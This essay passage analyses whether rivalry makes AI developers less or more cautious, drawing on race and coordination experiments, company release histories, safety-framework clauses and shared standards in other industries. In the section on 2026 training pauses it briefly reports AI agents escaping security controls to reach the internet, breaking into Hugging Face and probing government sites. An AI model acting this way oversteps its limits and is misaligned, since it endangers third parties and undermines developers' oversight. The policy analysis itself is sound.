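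The remaining option is for a developer to defer to the group even when it disagrees, for example by following existing rules or a majority vote. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that six or more would wrongly vote for release would be about 1 in 7,000. American microbiologists set a precedent for deferring in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until they settled on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

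Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem. If each of ten developers had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them blocked it. A vote among developers would also leave out most of the people a release affects.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that much of what people now recognize as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, supports this objection with cases such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. But such cases are a biased sample, because people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. The post also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

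Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes the more useful objection that society often has later checks. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly toxic malaria drug should usually pass it on, because years of testing will follow. The curse matters most for new technologies, lightly regulated areas, and small chances of enormous harm, and Armstrong places future AI in all three groups. The curse applies especially well to open weights because no one else can stop them after release. A hosted release is more like the malaria drug, since the developer can still add filters or shut it down.

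### How one release loosens the next review

In the curse, one firm's release doesn't change another firm's standards, but under a relative threshold it can. Suppose a developer follows a rule like DeepSeek's tiers, which require extra review for any model at least as capable as the best one with open weights. Suppose also that the best open model scores 60 on some test of dangerous ability and the best closed model scores 80.

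| Event | Best open model afterwards | Extra review required |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | For any model scoring 60 or more |
| Developer A reviews and publishes a model scoring 65 | 65 | For any model scoring 65 or more |
| Developer B, under the same rule, publishes a model scoring 63 | 65 | B's model needs none |

Without A's release, B's model would have needed the extra review. The EU code's exemption from security duties loosens in the same way. A rival can also loosen the rule without publishing any weights. A model scoring 85 faces the strictest tier because it is above the closed frontier, but it drops to the middle tier if a closed rival reaches 90.

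This makes one firm's mistake more important. Suppose harm becomes unacceptable at 62, and each firm's reviewers have a 10% chance of missing it. If A's reviewers miss it, B's staff never have to look. Under an absolute threshold at 62, B would have to review its own model, and if the two firms' errors were independent, the chance of both missing the danger would be 1%. It would be too late to recall A's weights, but B's reviewers could still uncover the mistake and warn defenders.

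### When a second release still adds harm

B can defend its release with the marginal-risk argument. Anyone who wants to misuse a model scoring 63 can already download one scoring 65, so withholding B's model would deprive honest users and protect almost nobody. The argument is right if B's model is no better at anything an attacker needs and no cheaper or easier to run. In that case, a rule that forced B to withhold the model would mostly punish B for coming second.

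The argument fails if a single score doesn't capture important differences between models. B's model could be worse on average but better at finding flaws in the software that hospitals use. It could also be much cheaper to run, just as DeepSeek's V4-Pro is much cheaper than GLM-5.2. Attackers can also combine models. If two models each independently find 30% of the flaws in a program, together they find 51%.

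Timing is a deeper problem for the marginal-risk test. Suppose the best open model scores 60, and firms A and B both finish models scoring 65 in the same week. Each can reason that its own release adds little because the other is about to publish. Each is right if the other goes ahead, but together they raise the best open score to 65, which would not have happened if both had waited. Marginal risk is a reasonable test when the other model is already public, but a bad one when that model is only expected, because every firm can then justify its release by pointing to another firm's plans.

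### Coordination in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups whose result depended on their lowest contributor. As Devetag and Ortmann (2006) recount in *When and Why?*, 14 to 16 participants each picked a number from 1 to 7 without talking. A participant's pay in each round depended on that number and on the lowest number anyone had picked:

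$$\text{pay in dollars} = 0.60 + 0.20 \times \text{lowest} - 0.10 \times \text{own}$$

Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 earned $0.10 if another person chose 1.

In the experiment, each player chose a number and was penalized for choosing one higher than the lowest in the group. If the number represents how strictly a developer reviews its models, the least cautious developer sets everyone's protection, and the others spend resources on precautions that achieve nothing. The groups quickly fell to 1 and stayed there over ten rounds. When the experimenters removed the penalty, many groups climbed to the best outcome. When the experimenters restored it, those groups fell again.

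Choices in this game collapsed because participants feared that someone else would choose low, and choosing 1 guaranteed 70 cents whatever the others did. Greed can't explain the collapse, since nobody gains by undercutting a group that has settled on 7. An AI firm could loosen its reviews out of the same fear, without wanting to beat anyone. Real developers can also gain by going first, so the pressure on them is probably stronger than in the game.

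Smaller groups did better. Two people who played each other repeatedly reached the best outcome, but pairs who changed partners every round did not. Other researchers have reproduced the collapse with 6 to 14 players. Devetag and Ortmann still conclude that such failures are likely to be the exception, because groups do better when the best outcome pays more, high choices cost less, or there are more rounds. In a related two-person game, failures were common without communication and still significant when only one player could send a message, but they disappeared when both could. This is encouraging for an industry with a handful of leading firms, provided that antitrust law allows them to talk to each other.

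### Cooperation and punishment in 16 cities

These games leave out national differences. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Students in groups of four each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group gained from contributions, but each student earned more by keeping the tokens. The groups played ten rounds this way and ten in which a student could also pay one token to take three away from another member. The table gives average contributions for six of the 16 cities.

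| City | Tokens contributed without punishment | Tokens contributed with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The gap between the most and least cooperative cities was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Punishment raised cooperation in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The main reason for this variation was that students in some cities often punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. The researchers call this *antisocial punishment* and suspect that much of it was revenge. Across the 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse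 tax evasion or fare-dodging.

The results give some support to the idea that national culture matters, but not to a simple contrast between China and the West. Students in both Chengdu and Melbourne contributed about four tokens fewer than those in Boston when punishment was possible. Culture also seemed to matter more once people could penalize each other. If that carries over to AI, national differences would show up more in how firms react to criticism from other firms than in whether they are willing to be careful. That is a big extrapolation from anonymous students in one city per country, except Switzerland, which had two.

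### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and paired up as rival technology companies in a race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

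Each Unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player reached it only by choosing Unsafe every time. Players therefore had a strong reason to be slightly less careful than their opponent. In a nine-round race, which was the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize. Even with a 90% maximum, the setback risk would be only 10%, and the player could expect about 99 points.

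The researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that players who liked risk in a separate test would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had. When the two were level and the player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times higher after an Unsafe move by the opponent.

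The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they caution that the results don't establish cause. An experimenter could test for cause by secretly controlling one player's moves.

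Nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe choices either. But the analysis compared only three groups (South Africans, Poles and everyone else), so it was a weak test of national culture.

Academics have been developing Intelligence Rising, a tabletop role-playing game about AI races, since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that its simulations support fears that competition leads to reckless adoption. This is weaker evidence than the online experiment, because the game's designers decide which events the cards and dice can produce.

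### From volunteers to firms

Volunteers play for small sums and can't harm anyone outside the game. An AI executive has far more to gain, and strangers may bear most of the harm from a mistake. In the race experiment, only the person who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment may understate how tempting a risk is when others would bear the harm. Executives also have lawyers to advise them, regulators to answer to and reputations to protect, all of which could make them more careful than an anonymous player. Their decisions pass through teams and committees, whereas each volunteer decided alone.

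Herrmann and colleagues compared places using undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background, a sensible way to keep other differences between the groups small. This choice also makes the results harder to apply to executives, who are older, work in a competitive business and know exactly which rivals they face.

The experiments are most useful for showing which conditions help or hurt cooperation, such as group size, communication and how much participants lose by being more careful than others. They can't show how many weeks of testing a firm would give up after a rival's launch. Researchers need to study how developers have reacted to real releases to estimate that.

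### When a cautious leader can raise standards

One firm's caution might also spread to its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

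In the race experiment, players were less likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen Safe, which gives this some support. But an announcement by the leader may not be enough, because one-way messages did not end coordination failures in the two-person coordination game.

Whether caution spreads depends partly on how much danger firms see in the technology. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own pace. If the risk of disaster is low, they race, and a lasting joint slowdown is not stable. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down are both stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. A leader that slows down has the best chance of influencing its rival in this intermediate range, but would have much less influence on a rival that thinks the danger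 is imaginary.

Rivals also have to be able to check that the leader is holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and never meet again. Firms that compete for years can respond if a rival breaks its word, but only if they know what the rival is doing. Publishing test results could therefore speed up a one-time race but help firms keep a long-term agreement.

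The leader can delay only if it is far enough ahead. In the race model, the highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by hostility, so a firm that is barely ahead can take few precautions. Moving first and in public also helps. Polborn notes that if developers choose their restrictions one after another instead of all at once, they can avoid the worse equilibria and settle on the safest one available.

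Even the safest equilibrium depends on the developer that most wants to win. If a leader persuades eight of its nine rivals to withhold their model weights, a dangerous ability still reaches the public when the ninth publishes. Persuading only some rivals helps more when models are hosted, because each firm that keeps its filters on leaves attackers with one less model to use.

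## How developers have responded to rivals' releases since 2019

Since 2019, developers have sometimes become less cautious after a rival's release and sometimes more cautious. ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 led other firms to release models they had held back or would have kept closed. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work while rivals were close behind, citing signs of danger.

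### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of the model's four versions because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It expected other groups to reproduce the model and hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss the risks.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy of OpenAI's full GPT-2 model and planned to publish it. After talking to OpenAI's staff, Leahy decided not to, arguing that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns even if this particular model was harmless. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They thought withholding it would protect nobody because so many other people could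 train one. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November.

Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 probably didn't force OpenAI to release the largest version. On 20 August, two days before the copy came out, OpenAI had written that it planned to publish that version within a few months. In November it said that it had kept to its plan, although larger models had come out since, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse. Knowing that others could copy the model may have influenced OpenAI more than any one copy did. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, so it knew that holding the model back would not work for long.

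The following year, Leahy reversed his approach to releasing models and helped found EleutherAI, which set out to publish an open equivalent of GPT-3.

### Google and Anthropic after ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but offered it to the public only in a limited trial. Its executives told staff that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In January 2023 The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February.

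Google's main business, its leadership and the laws it faced were much the same as ten weeks earlier, so ChatGPT probably caused the change. But its influence may have come partly from evidence that the public would forgive a flawed chatbot, since millions of people had used ChatGPT despite its mistakes.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. In March 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Firms rarely name rivals' progress so directly as a reason for releasing a model. The argument is reasonable, since releasing a model adds less risk when similar ones are already public, but it was also convenient for a start-up that needed revenue.

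### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. The model reasoned about as well as o1, then OpenAI's best released reasoning model. Its success persuaded the leaders of Z.AI, then called Zhipu, to open their flagship model too. Cheung and Wang quote the product director Li Zixuan describing the new strategy as "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it", meaning that the firm would attract users with free weights and then earn money from its API and other partnerships. Baidu, whose founder Robin Li had long argued for closed models, announced in February that it would publish the weights of its next Ernie models, and did so in June.

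It is not clear that either firm became less cautious. According to Li Zixuan, R1 changed what Z.AI's leaders expected to gain from publishing weights, and there is no sign that they had previously thought the weights too dangerous to publish. A firm that withholds its weights to earn revenue has not become less cautious if it later publishes them for the same reason. The new norm of publishing weights still mattered for safety later, because Z.AI was following it when its flagship model became good at hacking.

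OpenAI also reacted to R1. Eleven days after the model's release, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though not all of his colleagues agreed. In March he promised a model with open weights. OpenAI then delayed it twice, in June for what Altman described as a research advance and on 11 July for more safety tests. Moonshot published a strong open model, Kimi K2, the same day. OpenAI still took another 25 days to publish its own weights, on 5 August.

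So pressure from rivals probably helped change how OpenAI released its models, but it did not stop the firm from delaying for safety tests. In those tests, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the open-weight model for misuse and compared it with existing open models, including Chinese ones. They found that it might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not advance them much, and this finding contributed to the decision to publish. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had given OpenAI a motive to release open weights, and their models also made the added risk of doing so look acceptable.

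### Clauses about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to the safeguards it requires under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes the trigger as a rival releasing a "high-risk" system "without similar protections". OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of risk, on four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
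- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The second condition is a marginal-risk test, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has passed it. The fourth stops OpenAI from copying a careless rival completely, but it does not guarantee much protection, because if the rival has no working safeguards, almost any safeguard would be an improvement.

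Other firms have similar clauses. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, let the company substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading towards catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, if that created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had no list of conditions like OpenAI's, but whether the company adopted the framework's measures could depend on whether the rest of the field did.

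These clauses show that firms expect rivals to affect their own caution, but not that the firms have lowered safeguards in response. OpenAI appears never to have announced an adjustment under its clause. It could have tried to justify one after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, whose safeguards were easy to bypass. But OpenAI's best models were stronger, so removing their filters would probably have increased the overall risk and failed the clause's second condition.

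Competition can also reduce caution without any formal adjustment. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that competitive pressure was the cause, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the shorter test period alone how much of the time saved came from automation.

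### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this as a general commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. It would still delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

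Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped training while competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic also gave other reasons: its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, without help.

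Critics called the change a retreat. The old promise mattered most when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. Anthropic can also avoid the new promise by judging that its lead is too small, which will often be plausible in a close race. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, liked the emphasis on transparency but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

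The critics are right that Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's promises. It is the strongest written evidence that rivals can weaken a cautious developer's commitments, although Anthropic was responding to the pace of the whole industry rather than to one release. But the text is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do next. Six weeks later, the company became stricter in practice, at least for one model, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public although no written rule required it to.

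### Open developers become more cautious

Two Chinese developers of open models also became more cautious in 2026. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August for safety tests, and in December DeepSeek disclosed a policy requiring its ethics committee to approve the release of its most capable weights. According to Liu, DeepSeek still intends to keep publishing weights and presents the policy as a way to manage the risks while keeping the benefits of openness.

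Neither firm became as strict as Anthropic, and neither seems to have been responding mainly to a careful rival. DeepSeek posted its policy three days after Anthropic announced a delay in training, but it had already set up its committee and is unlikely to have designed a three-tier review in that time. The Chinese government is a more plausible influence on Z.AI. Cheung and Wang add that at a Ministry of Commerce meeting with Z.AI and other developers, held by early July, officials suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Z.AI announced its delay about five weeks later.

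### Pauses in training and in release

The American pauses of 2026 are easy to misread because some firms paused training and others paused releases. Pausing training delays models that the public might not have seen for months anyway, while withholding a finished model immediately costs the firm sales.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training: two weeks for models meant for release, longer for the largest planned run | Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
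| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got round security controls to reach the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Training: the next model's start moved from November to at least January | Better security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Release: new frontier models for general use | Filters against misuse not good enough |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Internal use: full access to one frontier model | More testing and stronger monitoring |

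OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking.

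Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to do so at the "Critical" level. The framework actually requires safeguards during development, which might require a pause. The threshold is absolute, so OpenAI could not avoid the requirement by citing a rival. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that Altman still expected to launch new models soon but said the pause would affect later releases.

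The September pause followed another incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI then tightened its standard for continuing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

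On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said there that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. This probably refers to the earlier pauses, because OpenAI was describing changes it had made since July. The statement does not show that OpenAI stopped releasing models, and Astra had gone on sale in September.

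Anthropic announced a six-week training delay and a separate pause in releases, which news reports often confused. The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) both present the six-week delay as a delay in release. But Johnson also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the separate pause in "the general release of new frontier models". That pause had already pushed back some launches and will last until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports it.

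Amodei considered six weeks a large concession. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that the leading American firms are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic was risking nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. Anthropic was also improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR estimate reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

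The loss could be smaller because Anthropic's engineers can keep improving existing models during a delay in pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. The loss from the release pause is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had models it could otherwise have sold.

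### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

New evidence of danger best explains OpenAI's pauses. Both followed incidents in which its models broke out of their limits, and the August pause came less than two weeks after OpenAI's warning about Astra. OpenAI paused even though it was behind at the time. Liu reports that its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some investors were disappointed. Under a simple race model, a firm in this position would cut precautions to catch up.

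Anthropic's argument for slowing down was partly a response to a rival's accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that every frontier firm should act as if the incident had happened to it, and admitted that less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. Firms can learn about risk from their rivals' experience. A rival's accident can make a firm more careful, whereas ChatGPT's apparent success had made Google less careful.

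Competition still limited how far Anthropic would go alone. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Anthropic itself will try 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wanted for the whole industry. Some of the difference may reflect the experimental nature of the trial, but the obvious reason for the rest is fear of losing ground to rivals.

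On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI also argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's pauses may therefore have made it easier for Anthropic to pause, because a firm loses less of its lead when its main rival has also slowed down.

Amodei thinks that caution also spreads through competition. The main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is recruitment. When candidates chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the firms they had turned down, and those firms then became much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is believable, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and Amodei doesn't name the practice or the firms. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might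 also exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to lead on safety, Anthropic also makes others race to build more powerful AI.

Political pressure and publicity are harder to rule out. Anthropic made its announcement weeks after a midterm election in which many voters had turned against AI, and 11 days after its shares began trading. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This would be surprising if investors saw the decision as a costly sacrifice, but rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend, and investors may have been reacting to those instead.

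Outsiders cannot verify that a pause is genuine either. Liu quotes online critics who suspected that laboratories might start citing safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Anthropic's move of more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, if it happens, would be harder to fake than a pause because rivals and former colleagues would notice.

### What a proper test would need

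None of these cases shows what a firm would have done if its rival had released nothing. To estimate that, researchers would need each firm's plans from before the rival's launch: the intended date and channel, the tests it meant to run, and the safeguards it required. They could then compare those plans with what the firm did. Launches that surprised the industry would be the most useful to study, because a firm that expects a rival's launch may change its plans in advance.

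A rival's launch rarely matters equally for every kind of risk, and researchers could use the difference to estimate its effect on a firm's safety testing. Suppose a firm plans 30 days of hacking tests and 30 days of biology tests, and a rival then publishes a model that is unusually good at hacking but ordinary at biology. If the firm cuts its biology tests to 27 days and its hacking tests to 18, general hurry could explain three of the 12 days cut from the hacking tests. The other nine would be a better estimate than the full 12 of how much the rival's hacking ability had loosened the firm's review.

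Researchers would also have to apply the firm's policy twice, once with the rival's model and once without it, because under relative thresholds like DeepSeek's, a firm can shorten its review after a rival's launch just by following its rules. A review shorter than those rules allow suggests a change in caution. The sample must include models that firms decided not to release, or researchers will miss the cases in which a rival's launch made a firm wait.

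Much of this information is secret, but outside evaluators may soon be able to collect it. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. They could record a release plan when staff first approve it and publish the plan after the launch. But one firm's records would not be enough, because a developer that invites observers may already be unusually careful and may become more so while they are watching.

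## Whether shared standards bring release decisions closer together

A developer that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals, so some developers now want rules that would bind those rivals too. A shared standard can settle four things: vocabulary, such as what counts as a "severe" risk; test methods, so that two laboratories get the same score for the same model; thresholds, the scores at which a developer must act; and the release decision itself. Developers can agree on one of these without agreeing on the next. For example, two firms could get the same score on the same hacking test and still disagree about whether to publish the model's weights.

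Other industries have reached common rules in three ways. A large market can lead foreign firms to follow its rules, experts can agree on how to test a product, and firms can inspect each other.

### Market access

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how markets can spread stricter standards, which he called the *California effect*. California limited car exhaust more tightly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling there. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level, and California then tightened its own again. German carmakers already built cleaner cars for America, so they supported stricter limits in Europe.

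Competition between governments can also loosen rules. An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and Delaware attracts companies with corporate law that managers like. Critics argue that other states then weaken their own laws to compete, a race to the bottom that Vogel called the Delaware effect. A company can change its legal home by filing paperwork, but it must meet California's rules to sell cars there.

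Suppose a firm earns $M$ in a strict market and meeting that market's rule costs $F$. Selling the stricter version everywhere else would cost a further $L$ in lost sales, while maintaining two versions would cost $S$. The firm will sell the strict version worldwide if

$$L < S \quad \text{and} \quad F + L < M.$$

If two versions are cheaper, it will sell two, and if neither option is worth $M$, it will leave.

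Paperwork requirements spread easily under these conditions. A developer that writes a safety report for the EU's code or California's SB 53 loses almost no sales elsewhere, so $L$ is close to zero. Filters on a hosted service spread less easily because a developer can easily set them differently for each country. The California effect is probably weakest for open weights. A developer that gives a model away may earn little from the strict market and can exclude that market in the licence, as Meta did with Llama 3.2 in Europe. Copies still circulate there despite the exclusion.

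### Medicines: the same tests, separate decisions

In 1990 drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating studies because each regulator wanted slightly different ones. For long-term toxicity tests in animals such as dogs, American regulators usually asked for 12 months and European ones for six. In 1998 the ICH settled on nine months for most drugs.

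Working groups of regulators and company scientists draft each guideline. The regulators publish the draft for comment, agree on a final text, and adopt it separately under their own laws. Since 2003, Europe and Japan have required companies to submit their evidence in a common format, which the United States also accepts, though one part of the application still differs by region.

A 1994 ICH guideline recommends that about 1,500 people take a drug meant for long-term use before it is approved, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, regulators can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 500, since $3/1500 = 0.002$. The guideline sets how much safety evidence regulators should have, but whether a risk of 1 in 500 is acceptable still depends on the disease and the regulator.

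Regulators can reach different decisions from the same evidence. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because the drug removed a protein from patients' brains. Six months later the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it. The committee reviewed the same main trials but was not convinced that removing the protein helped patients.

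The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that the ICH presented reductions in safety testing as scientific progress when they also suited companies that wanted to move faster. The nine-month compromise was stricter than Europe's old rule but looser than America's, so harmonizing does not necessarily mean adopting the most cautious standard.

An AI version of the ICH would lack two advantages that the ICH has. Companies follow ICH guidelines because a regulator can reject an application without the right data, whereas most AI developers don't need approval to release a model. Tests for new drugs also stay useful for decades, while a benchmark can become too easy for AI models within months. The council took about ten years to agree on its common format, by which time an AI test would be long out of date.

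### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. An INPO team, which includes staff borrowed from other utilities, spends about two weeks watching people work. It grades the plant from 1 to 5 and reports to the utility's chief executive, but not to the public. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO's president showed all the chief executives each other's grades at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

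Utilities cooperated mainly because another serious accident at any plant could have led the public or the government to close them all, which is what the title of Rees's book refers to. American utilities also mostly served separate regions, so a manager could explain a problem to a visitor from another utility without losing customers.

Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. INPO told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

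Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

Operators around the world copied the idea after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with both Soviet and Western members. WANO had less leverage over its members because they shared no regulator or insurer. TEPCO belonged to WANO for two decades before the meltdowns at its Fukushima plant. WANO then decided to review every plant at least once every four years instead of six, and to examine emergency plans and plant design more closely. It keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members ignore them.

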